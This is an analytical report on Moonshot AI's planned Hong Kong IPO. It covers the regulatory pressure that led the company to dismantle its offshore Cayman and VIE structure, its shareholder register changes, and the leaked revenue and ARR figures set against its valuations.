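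Bloomberg reported on 4 September that Moonshot was seeking up to $5 billion and had added Bank of America as overall coordinator, with CICC, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs as sponsors, according to *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026), from The Next Web (TNW). The exchange lets a company appoint more coordinators until two weeks after it applies, so it is plausible that Bank of America joined around the time of the filing.

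Moonshot did not confirm any of this.

| Report | Date | Moonshot's response | Source for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early talks with CICC and Goldman Sachs | 26 March 2026 | Declined to comment | China Daily |
| Resolution sent to shareholders | 19 July 2026 | Did not respond | 李 |
| Application possible in August, for about $3 billion | July or August 2026 | Called the report inaccurate | KrASIA |
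| Confidential application | 2 September 2026 | Would not comment on market rumours; had nothing to disclose | 晚点LatePost |
| Listing planned for the first quarter of 2027 | 6 October 2026 | Did not respond during the national holiday | 凤凰网 |

Moonshot's only denial concerned a story in IFR, a Reuters capital markets publication. KrASIA did not specify what Moonshot objected to. The August date was at worst a few days early, since LatePost placed the filing in the week beginning Monday 31 August. The $3 billion figure appeared again in September, from both Reuters' source and IFR. Moonshot may have been denying a detail that never became public, or the plan may have changed afterwards, but in either case the denial did not mean that no listing was coming.

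Moonshot's other responses also don't show whether it filed. Hong Kong restricts what applicants may say publicly about an offering before the hearing, so a company that had filed would decline to comment, but one that had not might do the same. The application is confidential, so no public document can confirm it either. The evidence that Moonshot filed therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to several news organisations and from visible preparations. The strongest evidence of preparation is a corporate record showing that its mainland company became a joint-stock company on 29 July. Together, this evidence makes the filing very likely, and much better supported than the talks were in March.

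As with the leaked valuations, the people who disclosed the listing plans may have had something to gain, since the March, July and September reports all appeared while Moonshot was selling shares. KrASIA noted that investors in the $50 billion round hoped to buy before a listing, after which their shares would be easier to sell. News of an approaching IPO makes the shares more attractive to such investors. But Moonshot was raising money for most of 2026, so a report about its listing would probably have coincided with a funding round whatever the source's motives.

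### Size, timetable and the Shanghai option

Either reported amount would make Moonshot's IPO one of the largest in Hong Kong recently. In its review *2026年上半年境内企业赴境外上市小结* (王, 张 and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Han Kun counted 82 mainland companies that listed in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026. Their IPOs raised HK$2.37 billion on average and HK$20.1 billion at most. At $3 billion, or about HK$23.4 billion, Moonshot's IPO would exceed the largest of these. At $5 billion, or about HK$39 billion, it would also exceed the largest of 2025, which Han Kun put at HK$35.7 billion (汉坤, 2026).

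The two figures need not conflict, because Bloomberg's was an upper limit. At a valuation of $50 billion before the offering, Moonshot would sell 5.7% of its enlarged share capital to raise $3 billion and 9.1% to raise $5 billion. TNW advised treating the higher figure as the latest version of a number that was still changing. Bloomberg's sources still spoke of up to $5 billion in October, but the final amount will depend on orders the banks have yet to take.

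The expected date moved back slightly. IPO Zaozhidao had reported that the listing would come by the end of 2026 or in the first quarter of 2027, and IFR gave the same range in September, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4*. Bloomberg also reported in September that the company could list in 2026. By 6 October, Bloomberg's sources expected a listing in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest, with preliminary investor meetings starting as soon as October, though they said the timing could still change. This is close to the July estimate, since six months from the shareholder resolution would be mid-January.

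As of early December 2026, Moonshot had not published a prospectus and there were no reports of a hearing. A listing in the first quarter of 2027 is still possible, given how late the papers of Zhipu and MiniMax appeared. The prospectus should be more useful than any of the reports. Hong Kong normally requires the accounts in a prospectus to end no more than six months before the prospectus date. If Moonshot publishes in the first quarter, its audited figures would therefore have to run past June 2026 and cover at least the first weeks of K3 sales.

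A second listing in Shanghai is more tentative. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributed the idea to Moonshot's need for cash and to concerns about the crowded IPO queue in Hong Kong. Shanghai would give Moonshot access to mainland investors, and its listed rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, were already preparing mainland listings. MiniMax signed a listing guidance agreement, an early formal step towards a mainland IPO, at the end of May, less than five months after its Hong Kong debut. *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (China Daily, 2026) linked both rivals' plans to the rising cost of computing power, training and expansion abroad.

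Chinese accounts of Bloomberg's October story described only a Hong Kong offering. If Moonshot also seeks a Shanghai listing, it will probably list in Hong Kong first, as its rivals did. Its Hong Kong application is already under way, and a mainland IPO would need its own guidance period and application.

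## Rules and company records on who may own and list Moonshot

Before Moonshot could list in Hong Kong, it had to change which company its investors owned. Its foreign investors had put most of their money into a Cayman Islands company rather than the Beijing company that builds Kimi. Chinese start-ups had used this arrangement for two decades. In March 2026, China's securities regulator, the CSRC, confirmed that it had told some companies to abandon the arrangement.

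### The chain from investors to the business

In a red-chip structure, a company registered outside mainland China owns or controls a mainland business. The usual chain runs as follows:

- Investors and founders own shares in a Cayman Islands company.
- The Cayman company owns a Hong Kong company.
- The Hong Kong company owns a subsidiary in mainland China.
- That subsidiary either owns the operating business or controls it through contracts.

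In a variable interest entity, or VIE, the founders own the operating company on paper but sign contracts that pass its profits to the subsidiary and let the subsidiary direct it. Moonshot had a Cayman company and a VIE, according to TNW's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*.

Companies use contracts because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in some industries. Foreigners may generally own no more than half of a company that provides value-added telecom services, which include many internet businesses. A pilot scheme announced in 2024 lifts the cap for certain services in approved parts of Beijing and three other places. It is unclear how far such limits apply to a developer of language models. Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) describes a grey area created by the rules on data security, algorithms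 and AI registration.

The other reason was access to dollars. Foreign funds prefer to hold shares in an offshore company, where they can negotiate preferred shares under familiar law and later sell them without moving money out of mainland China. Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and others put more than $2.2 billion into Moonshot through offshore vehicles, Caixin reported. In return they got a claim on the Cayman company but did not own the Beijing business. If the Beijing business's registered owners had broken the contracts, the investors would have had to enforce them in China against the people running the company.

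### What the CSRC changed

The 2023 rules on overseas listings still permit red chips and VIEs, as the law firm Withers explained in *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). But the CSRC began asking applicants to show why they needed an offshore parent, and told some of them, case by case, to remove it first.

Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) reported the clampdown on 17 March, three days after the story about Moonshot's $18 billion valuation, and said it stopped short of an outright ban. The CSRC then confirmed that some red-chip companies had received guidance to unwind their structures, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). According to an unofficial memo summarised by Particle News, the targets were "new red chips" that operate largely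 in mainland China, a description that fits Moonshot.

The preferred alternative, already the more common route, is for a mainland company to issue H shares, which trade in Hong Kong. ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* cites Han Kun figures, based on CSRC data, of 38 direct Hong Kong listings and 31 indirect ones (through an offshore parent) in 2024, then 102 direct and 29 indirect in 2025. About 27 of the 186 companies that applied in Hong Kong between January and 18 March 2026 were red chips, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2026, there were 186 companies listed* (2026).

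Approvals fell much further than applications. Withers wrote that only one red chip reportedly got CSRC clearance for Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025. Twenty seems high if there were 29 in all of 2025, but a fall to one would be sharp even from a third of that number. Approvals were even rarer for VIEs. Caixin counted 28 VIEs among 470 filings since the 2023 rules took effect. The CSRC cleared one of them, Manycore Tech, on 12 February and approved no others in the following two months.

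Moonshot's rival MiniMax listed in January with a Cayman company and a VIE. At about the same time, Moonshot was telling its staff that it was in no hurry to list. Within weeks, the route MiniMax had taken was nearly closed. An earlier application from Moonshot might not have succeeded, but by waiting, the company probably lost the chance to apply that way.

Officials have given only general reasons, mainly unclear ownership and regulatory risk, but anonymous sources have been more specific. Three people told Reuters, in a story carried by Khaleej Times, that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was worried about weak oversight of how red chips spent the money they raised. Lawyers and bankers told ION Analytics that Beijing also wanted to limit capital outflows, discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries and keep important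 assets, including AI models and data, under mainland companies. The authorities can regulate a listed H-share company directly and see when its foreign holders take their money out.

### Manus and the limits of an offshore address

Manus, a developer of AI agents, went much further than Moonshot in moving abroad. It began in China and raised $75 million in spring 2025 in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm. After critics objected to American money going to a Chinese competitor, Manus cut its Chinese offices, moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore and blocked Chinese visitors from its website. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion.

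On 27 April 2026 the NDRC announced an order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. By then the deal had closed and Meta had integrated the business, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The announcement gave no reasons beyond a reference to laws and regulations, and Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported it in one sentence.

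Lawyers have had to infer the reasons, and they disagree on whether China's export controls covered Manus' technology. Withers thinks China probably classed the technology behind Manus' agents as a restricted export. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) argues that China's export catalogue does not specifically cover AI agents or language models, so regulators turned to the foreign-investment security review. That review has a broader test, covering "important information technology" that may affect national security, and it allows regulators to reverse a completed deal. Morgan Lewis' reading fits the order better, since the order came from the security-review office. Both firms agree that regulators cared more about where the technology came from than where the company was registered.

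The case affected Moonshot indirectly, since nobody was trying to buy the company and its team had stayed in Beijing. It made a Cayman parent less valuable by showing that one would not keep Chinese regulators away. The security review can also cover minority investments that give a foreign investor significant influence over a company's staff, finances or technology, which leaves some doubt over large foreign stakes in any Chinese AI developer.

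It is less certain that Manus caused the CSRC's change of policy. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*, relaying The Information, says Meta's attempted purchase of Manus helped trigger the change. The purchase could have influenced the March guidance, but the April order came too late. A banker told ION Analytics that in 2025 the CSRC had already started asking red chips to restructure. If so, Manus more likely strengthened an existing policy than started one.

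Manus' founders later considered a plan resembling Moonshot's. They were in early talks to raise about $1 billion, buy the company back from Meta, turn it into a Chinese joint venture and list it in Hong Kong, according to Briefs' *Manus Is Trying To Raise $1 Billion* (2026).

### American limits on investing in Chinese AI

Since 2 January 2025, a US Treasury rule has banned Americans from making some investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and has required them to report others. How the rule treats an AI company depends on what its systems do. The rule covers Hong Kong and Macau as well as mainland China, so a Hong Kong parent company would not have exempted Moonshot.

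An American fund must work out for itself whether a deal is banned, reportable or exempt, and risks civil or criminal penalties if it is wrong. A later law, the COINS Act, requires the Treasury to set up a process for giving advisory opinions, but Morgan Lewis wrote in May 2026 that no such process was available yet.

Some Chinese start-ups had hoped to escape the rule by moving abroad and cutting their ties with China. Morgan Lewis argues that the Manus order weakened that strategy, because American regulators can now cite it as evidence that such companies remain under Chinese authority. Moonshot never had a strong case for escaping the rule this way because its research and staff are in Beijing, so it gave up little protection from American rules by moving its investors into a mainland company.

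Withers cites news reports that Moonshot, ByteDance and other large Chinese technology companies need Beijing's approval before they accept American capital, so an American investor might have to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. Warren Yang argues in *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation* that restrictions on Western investors leave Chinese developers dependent on a much smaller pool of domestic money.

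Dollar funds include more than American funds, though, and many have their staff in Hong Kong or mainland China. In August 2026, one of them, Moonshot's early investor Monolith, was planning a new fund of about $500 million for Chinese AI, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面“金主”再募5亿美元，重仓中国AI* (2026). It had not yet raised the money, but the plan suggests that the CSRC's policy had not deterred such investors.

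### How Moonshot moved its ownership to Beijing

In late March the Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot might replace its Cayman company with one in mainland China or Hong Kong. Moving to Hong Kong would have left it a red chip, because Hong Kong companies are also outside the mainland system. Moonshot had still not decided in mid-April, according to three sources cited in Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026).

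StepFun, a Shanghai rival, had already converted its main company on 3 April into a joint-stock company, the form needed to issue H shares. Several of its shareholders were state-linked funds, which need approval to invest abroad and so cannot easily hold shares in a Cayman company. Moonshot had more to lose from converting because it had raised so much of its money offshore. Caixin reported that Moonshot would have to renegotiate stock options and investors' rights to sell or redeem their shares, and that the whole process would take six to twelve months. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons was advising AI companies not to rush.

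Moonshot first asked for a waiver so that it could keep its structure. In the week of 18 May it gave up and told shareholders by email that it would dismantle the structure. TNW attributed the news to the South China Morning Post, while CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* relayed Bloomberg's account of the email. Both reports presented the decision as a sign that Moonshot was unlikely to get the waiver.

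Under the plan Bloomberg described, Moonshot would become a joint venture, here meaning a mainland company with Chinese and foreign shareholders, so that dollar funds such as IDG and 5Y Capital could stay invested. A fund that had owned part of a Cayman company would own part of the Beijing company directly, which is a stronger claim on the business than a set of contracts. But if the 50% cap applied to any of Moonshot's services, foreign shareholders together could hold no more than half of the company.

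In the same week, on 19 May, Yicai Global (2026), citing the financial news service Cailianshe, reported that two state-linked investors, China Mobile and the Beijing AI Industry Fund, were on Moonshot's latest shareholder list. Having state-linked investors was one of StepFun's reasons for becoming a mainland company, and Moonshot now had that reason too.

The conversion to a joint-stock company took place on 29 July. On 13 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot was closing the Cayman company and moving investors' stakes to the main Chinese operating company. According to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), Moonshot would buy back early investors' Cayman shares, and those investors would put the money into the Chinese company. They might still be able to trade in dollars through entities outside the mainland, though it is not clear how.

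Moonshot therefore seems to have applied to list before it had finished restructuring. The November report shows that a central part of the work remained, although The Information had written in September that the company "went through an overhaul", which suggested the work was over. Six to twelve months from the May notice is November 2026 to May 2027, and Moonshot would need to finish in the earlier part of that range to list in the first quarter.

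### What the move could cost investors

The tax on the buyback may depend on its price. Suppose a fund paid $10 million for Cayman shares that are now worth $100 million. If Moonshot buys them at $100 million and the fund reinvests all of it, the fund keeps its stake, but a tax authority may treat the $90 million gain as income. At an illustrative rate of 10%, the fund would owe $9 million despite keeping no cash from the sale. A buyback at the original $10 million might avoid that bill, but the fund would then need a separate agreement giving it far more than $10 million worth of shares in the Chinese company. The reports do not give the price Moonshot is using. 钛媒体 names valuation, tax and later exit as the main difficulties.

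Investors worry about selling their shares and getting their money out because mainland China controls the movement of money across its borders. A foreign fund that sells shares in a mainland company may need to comply with currency rules before it can move the proceeds abroad. Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities and Futures Professional Association also told Reuters that investors would have to accept a 12-month lock-up after listing. That is a long time to hold shares in a volatile sector, and a fund close to the end of its term may not be able to wait.

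Foreign holders could also lose some of the control they negotiated offshore, because their rights to redeem shares or approve major decisions have to work under Chinese company law after the move. TNW asked whether Moonshot would need to convert its dollar rounds into renminbi agreements, which could change what Western investors hold. But a mainland structure removes the risk that the VIE contracts fail and makes a listing possible. An investor who insisted on keeping the Cayman company might have had no public market to sell into.

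### What the company register shows

Mainland companies must register their legal form, directors and capital, and commercial databases republish these records. The Cayman Islands does not publish companies' shareholder lists. The mainland side of Moonshot's ownership is therefore partly public, but most information about the offshore side comes from leaks.

The company register confirmed that Moonshot had converted to a joint-stock company, part of the plan it had described to shareholders in May. 钛媒体's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记，市场主体类型变更为股份有限公司* gives the date of the conversion and names a new director, Zhang Yutong, and a head of finance, Song Sijia.

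Three increases in registered capital are harder to interpret. In July it rose from 1 million yuan to about 1.52 million as new shareholders joined, according to 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). 第一财经's *月之暗面增资至224万 增幅约47%* (2026) reported a rise to 2.24 million in August, and 界面新闻's *月之暗面增资至约1158万元，增幅约417%* (2026) reported the largest, to about 11.58 million, on 22 September. These sums are tiny beside the billions Moonshot raised because registered capital normally counts only the face value of shares, while most of what an investor pays goes into reserves. The increases still matter for ownership because they show how many new shares there might be relative to the old ones.

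Caixin reported in April that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, held 78.968% of the Beijing company. The last column below shows his calculated stake if he had received none of the new capital.

| Reported | Registered capital (yuan) | New part as share of total | Yang's stake if Yang received none | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1.00 million | – | 79.0% | Caixin |
| 9 July | 1.52 million | 34% | 51.8% | 鞭牛士 |
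| 14 August | 2.24 million | 32% | 35.3% | 第一财经 |
| 24 September | 11.58 million | 81% | 6.8% | 界面新闻 |

In a VIE, the registered owners have signed away most of the benefit of their shares, so these percentages do not measure Yang's share of Moonshot's value. Yang could hold 79% of the Beijing company while Alibaba and other investors held large stakes in the Cayman company that controlled it.

The new holders' percentages were also misleading during the move. A 34% stake would have been worth almost $7 billion at the May round's $20 billion valuation, more than three times what that round raised. The most likely explanation is that the Cayman investors still held their claims through the contracts and were not yet on the register, which inflated the percentages of those who were.

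September's increase cannot have been an ordinary sale of new shares either, since Moonshot would hardly have sold 81% of itself three weeks after applying to list. Moonshot may have given all existing shareholders extra shares in proportion to their holdings, which would have left Yang's percentage stake unchanged. Or foreign investors' stakes may have begun to move over from the Cayman company, which would fit the November report. The published entry doesn't show which happened, but the prospectus should.

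A dispute with Yang's earlier start-up, Recurrent AI, suggests that the founder's economic stake in Moonshot is far below 79%. Reuters' *Exclusive-Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026) reported that Recurrent received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares and that it and its investors want compensation equal to another 10.5%. One person valued that claim at more than $700 million when Moonshot was worth $30 billion. On those figures, 10.5% of the original shares equals about 2.3% of the company, so all the original shares would make up only about 22%. This is a rough estimate based on one person's valuation, and Yang may have received more shares since.

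A register does not show every claim on a company, as this dispute illustrates. On 11 March, three days before Bloomberg's funding report, Recurrent's lawyers wrote to Moonshot's investors accusing Yang and a co-founder, Zhang Yutao, of enriching themselves at Recurrent's expense. Yang has denied wrongdoing, and Reuters could not verify the letter's claims. Settlement talks were still under way in October. People familiar with the matter did not expect the dispute to stop the IPO, though one said it could complicate the process.

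The evidence for state-linked shareholders varies. It is strongest for a technology fund of the national social security system, which the July entry names. For China Mobile, the evidence is Cailianshe's account of a shareholder list and Reuters, which also named the company as a backer in October. For the Beijing AI Industry Fund, it is Cailianshe's account alone. The reports don't give the sizes of the stakes, and having a state-linked shareholder does not by itself mean state control.

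KrASIA reported that the National AI Industry Investment Fund was said to be a lead investor in July, but this remains unconfirmed. According to 赵, an official of China's industry ministry said on 19 October that the 60-billion-yuan fund (about $8.4 billion) had invested in a number of good projects, but the official did not name the companies or give amounts. The published register entries do not name the fund either, but that proves little because the public register has to name only the founding shareholders of a joint-stock company. An investor that bought shares after 29 July might never appear there.

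Some owners also hold their stakes indirectly. Yusys Technologies, a listed Chinese software company, said in July that it held Moonshot equity through a special-purpose fund, according to 第一财经's *宇信科技：公司通过投资专项基金来投资月之暗面股权* (2026). The register would show at most the fund's name. Caixin reported that Moonshot has warned of fake advertisements for pre-IPO shares, so a buyer offered a stake through an intermediary would need to see the fund's records as well.

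## Revenue figures for Moonshot and the multiples they imply

Moonshot had not published accounts by early December 2026, so its investors judged each new price from the revenue figures the company chose to show them. Most of the figures that reached the press are ARR rather than revenue earned over a full year, and few come from named sources.

### Where the figures come from

The earliest figures are growth rates without amounts. Yang told staff in his December letter that the number of paying users had grown by more than 170% a month between September and November 2025, according to CnTechPost. At that rate, 1,000 paying users would become about 7,300 in two months. Such growth is much easier from a small base, and Moonshot had begun charging for K2 only in October, as Cheng reported in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*.

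Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January. On 24 February, TechNode's *Kimi’s Moonshot AI sees revenue surge, secures over $700 million* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that K2.5 had brought in more revenue in the previous 20 days than the whole company had in 2025. On 14 March, one of Bloomberg's sources said that after the launch of Kimi Claw, Moonshot's answer to a popular open-source agent called OpenClaw, monthly sales exceeded the total for 2025.

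Dollar amounts came later, in a 30 March report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, whose unnamed sources said Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed $100 million in early March. CnTechPost relayed the report in *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Bloomberg's story on the $18 billion valuation had appeared two weeks earlier, so most of its readers would have had no ARR figure to compare the valuation with.

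The April figure of $200 million has better support. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) attributes it to both LatePost and a financial adviser's statement. TechNode attributes both the March and April figures to Wang Xinyu, an investor at Meituan's venture arm, which had just bought shares and had no reason to understate the figures. Shanghai Securities News dated the $200 million to May, according to 钛媒体's *ARR破3亿美元，月之暗面估值增至315亿美元*.

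Moonshot told prospective investors that ARR had passed $300 million in mid-June, as 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*. More than 70% of revenue then came from the API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said publicly that API revenue had grown 400%, but 李 does not give the period. According to 晚点LatePost, Zhang Yutong, the company's president, wrote on social media on 18 July, a day after K3's release, that ARR from businesses had multiplied and had its largest one-day rise, but gave no amount.

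Bloomberg reported in September that Moonshot had told investors its ARR passed $1 billion in August and that it was aiming for $2 billion by year-end, according to *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026). Sacra gives $1 billion for August as its own estimate, but its April and June figures match the press reports, so the estimate may not be independent evidence.

| Period | Figure | Origin | Source |
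|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | Paying users up over 170% a month | Founder's letter to staff | CnTechPost |
| February 2026 | 20 days of K2.5 revenue above all of 2025 | Unnamed sources | TechNode |
| After Kimi Claw's launch | Monthly sales above all of 2025 | One unnamed source | Bloomberg |
| Early March | ARR of $100 million | Unnamed sources, later a named investor | CnTechPost; TechNode |
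| April | ARR of $200 million | Named investor and financial adviser | TechNode; Gordon |
| Mid-June | ARR of $300 million | Company to investors, through an unnamed person | 李 |
| July | Business ARR up several-fold | Moonshot's president | 晚点LatePost |
| August | ARR above $1 billion | Company to investors, through unnamed people | 杨 |
| August | ARR of $1 billion | Outside estimate | Sacra |
| Early October | ARR of about $1 billion, with $2 billion expected in December | Unnamed sources | 赵 |

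### Checking the comparison with 2025

The two claims about 2025 are compatible, because if 20 days of sales exceeded the previous year's total, a full month at the same pace did too. They may well be one talking point that changed as it was repeated. GMT8 Press' *Kimi's paying user orders surged by 80 times* (2026) credits the 20-day record to K2.5 and Kimi Claw together. GMT8 Press' *Kimi's valuation has risen to 18 billion US dollars* (2026) still dated the record to "the past 20 days" in mid-March, nearly three weeks after TechNode's report.

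Neither TechNode nor Bloomberg gave Moonshot's total revenue for 2025, and the company has not published it, but the ARR figure allows a rough ceiling. If $100 million in early March meant the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, Moonshot was selling about $8.3 million a month, and its 2025 revenue must have been lower than that. The 20-day version lowers the ceiling to about $5.5 million. With either ceiling, the December valuation of $4.3 billion would have been more than 500 times the company's 2025 revenue.

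A free chatbot could have a total this low. Sacra estimates that Kimi had roughly 9 million monthly users at the end of 2025, so $8.3 million would be a little under a dollar per user. But the sources may have counted money received instead of revenue earned. Jiemian reported that some business customers had committed tens of millions of dollars, partly in advance, to get computing power ahead of others. A prepayment counts as revenue only as the company delivers the service. A single $20 million prepayment would have been larger than two months of sales at the March rate, so if the sources included such sums, revenue in 2025 could have been well above $8.3 million.

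Data from the payments company Stripe, reported by GMT8 Press, adds little independent support for Moonshot's revenue figures. Orders from individual Kimi subscribers rose 8,280% in January and another 123.8% in February, a 188-fold increase in two months. Moonshot told investors only that paying users had quadrupled after K2.5 came out. The most likely reason for the gap is that very few Kimi payments went through Stripe in December. The data also counts orders regardless of their size and leaves out business customers.

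### The two meanings of ARR

晚点LatePost distinguishes two measures that companies call ARR. *Annual recurring revenue* comes from software subscriptions. It is fairly stable from month to month, and a company can forecast it if it knows how many customers renew. *Annual run rate* is all recent income, including API charges and one-off projects, scaled up to a year. Anthropic uses the run rate, while Zhipu and MiniMax have not clearly explained which they mean.

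Chinese reports on Moonshot use the term for recurring revenue, but its figures are probably a run rate because more than 70% of its income comes from an API that charges by use.

A run rate depends heavily on which period a company chooses to annualize. For example, a developer might earn $5 million a month for eleven months, then release a new model and earn $10 million in the twelfth, half of it in the first week.

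| Period used | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch week | $5 million × 52 | $260 million |
| Launch month | $10 million × 12 | $120 million |
| Last three months | $20 million × 4 | $80 million |
| Revenue earned over the year | 11 × $5 million + $10 million | $65 million |

If sales then settle at $6 million a month, the company will earn $72 million over the next year, yet in launch month it could truthfully have told investors that its ARR was $120 million. According to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*, the Financial Times warned in August that income from usage fluctuates and that AI companies do not all calculate ARR from the same period. ARR can also understate future revenue, since a company that keeps growing will earn more over the next year than its latest month implies.

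Moonshot's ARR of $1 billion dates from the month after K3's launch, so it may include a temporary surge. Bloomberg's reports give some reason to suspect this. Bloomberg reported in September that ARR had passed $1 billion in August, but in October, according to 赵, its sources put ARR at about $1 billion. They may have been repeating the August figure. If not, growth had stalled for more than a month, and Moonshot would have to double its sales in the last quarter to reach its target.

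Actual revenue for 2026 will be far below either figure. If ARR moved in a straight line between the reported points, Moonshot earned roughly $300 million from early March to early October. By the same method, full-year revenue would be about $550 million if ARR stays at $1 billion, and about $700 million if it reaches $2 billion in mid-December. These estimates are based on leaked numbers. October's $50 billion valuation is 50 times ARR and roughly 70 to 90 times estimated 2026 revenue.

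### Valuation over ARR from March to October

| Month | Valuation | Latest reported ARR | Revenue multiple (valuation ÷ ARR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $18 billion, sought | $100 million | 180 |
| May 2026 | $20 billion | $200 million | 100 |
| July 2026 | $35 billion | $300 million | 117 |
| October 2026 | About $50 billion | About $1 billion | 50 |

Moonshot's valuation nearly tripled between March and October, but its ARR rose tenfold, so investors were paying much less for each dollar of ARR. At March's multiple, the company would have been worth $180 billion in October.

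ARR is changing so fast that a multiple can be out of date within weeks. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants a $30bn valuation six months after being worth $4bn* (2026) calculated a multiple of 150 on 8 June, using April's ARR. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) used the mid-June figure and got 100 for the same valuation. The July multiple of 117 is probably too high, because investors completed that round after K3 came out, but the latest ARR figure was from before the release. If ARR was by then halfway between the June and August figures, at $650 million, the multiple would be about 54.

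The March multiple of 180 needs the same correction. Investors most likely bought their shares in May, at a valuation of $18 billion before the new money. If so, they paid 90 times ARR before the new money and 100 times after it, rather than 180, because ARR had doubled by then.

The lower multiple does not make October's price a bargain. Buyers in the spring were paying for a tenfold rise in sales that had not happened yet. Investors have less reason to expect another tenfold rise, to $10 billion in ARR, in five months.

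### What a buyer at $18 billion needed

Suppose a fund invested at the March valuation of $18 billion, including its own cash, and wanted a return of 25% a year for five years. The shares that existed after its investment would have to triple in value, to about $55 billion in total. Moonshot would also issue new shares in that time. If those made up a fifth of the company after five years, the whole company would need to be worth about $69 billion. A fifth is a modest assumption, because July's round alone sold a tenth of the company.

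If investors in 2031 were willing to pay 25 times yearly profit, Moonshot would need a profit of about $2.75 billion a year. That multiple is generous for a company whose fastest growth may be behind it. The revenue needed to earn that profit depends on Moonshot's net margin, the share of revenue left after all costs.

| Net margin in 2031 | Revenue needed | Multiple of March ARR | Growth needed each year |
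|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $27.5 billion | 275 | 208% |
| 20% | $13.7 billion | 137 | 168% |
| 30% | $9.2 billion | 92 | 147% |

Sales would have to multiply by about 2.5 to 3 every year for five years. The margins would also be hard to achieve. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) puts MiniMax's 2025 gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, at 25.4%. At that gross margin, a company could keep 20% of revenue as profit only if research, marketing and administration together cost less than 6% of revenue, which is hard to imagine while it trains a new model every few months. Moonshot would need either a much higher gross margin or revenue towards the top of the table.

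Moonshot is well ahead of this schedule so far. It had $1 billion of ARR in August and would reach $13.7 billion by March 2031 if it grew a little under 80% a year. For a fund that bought at $50 billion in October to earn the same return, Moonshot would need about $38 billion of revenue at a 20% margin, so sales would have to more than double every year from a base ten times as large.

### The growth case and the subscription pause

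In hindsight, the best argument for the March price is the company's later growth. The $18 billion valuation was 18 times August's ARR and would be nine times December's target. Early buyers also made large gains on paper. By October, shares bought in May at a $20 billion valuation had risen about 2.25 times in price, if the $50 billion valuation was pre-money. The headline valuation rose more because part of its increase was new investors' cash.

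Sacra reports that Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February, and that more than 70% of new users after K3's release came from outside China. Moonshot was winning these customers without being the cheapest supplier. Gordon lists K3 at $15 per million output tokens, more than three times the $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and well above the $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3 was still far cheaper than the leading American model, Claude Fable 5, which cost $50.

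Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on Sunday 19 July because requests for K3 over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and nearly reached the limit of its computing clusters, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reported that existing subscribers kept their full benefits. Moonshot said it would reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity, Liu and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*.

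The shortage after the launch is some of the best evidence in the growth case, because Moonshot announced it publicly and gave up income by turning away paying customers. If 100,000 people had been unable to buy the $19-a-month plan, Moonshot would have missed about $23 million of ARR. A shortage also brings good publicity, but at the expense of that lost revenue.

The pause also shows that computing power, and not only demand, limits what Moonshot can sell. Unlike a traditional software company, which can sell another copy at almost no cost, Moonshot needs more chips to sell more, and American export controls restrict its access to the best ones. Training the much larger K4 it wants would take more of Nvidia's advanced processors, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*. Chips cannot serve K3's customers while they are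 training K4. ARR still more than tripled between June and August, so Moonshot must have found more capacity or earned more from what it had.

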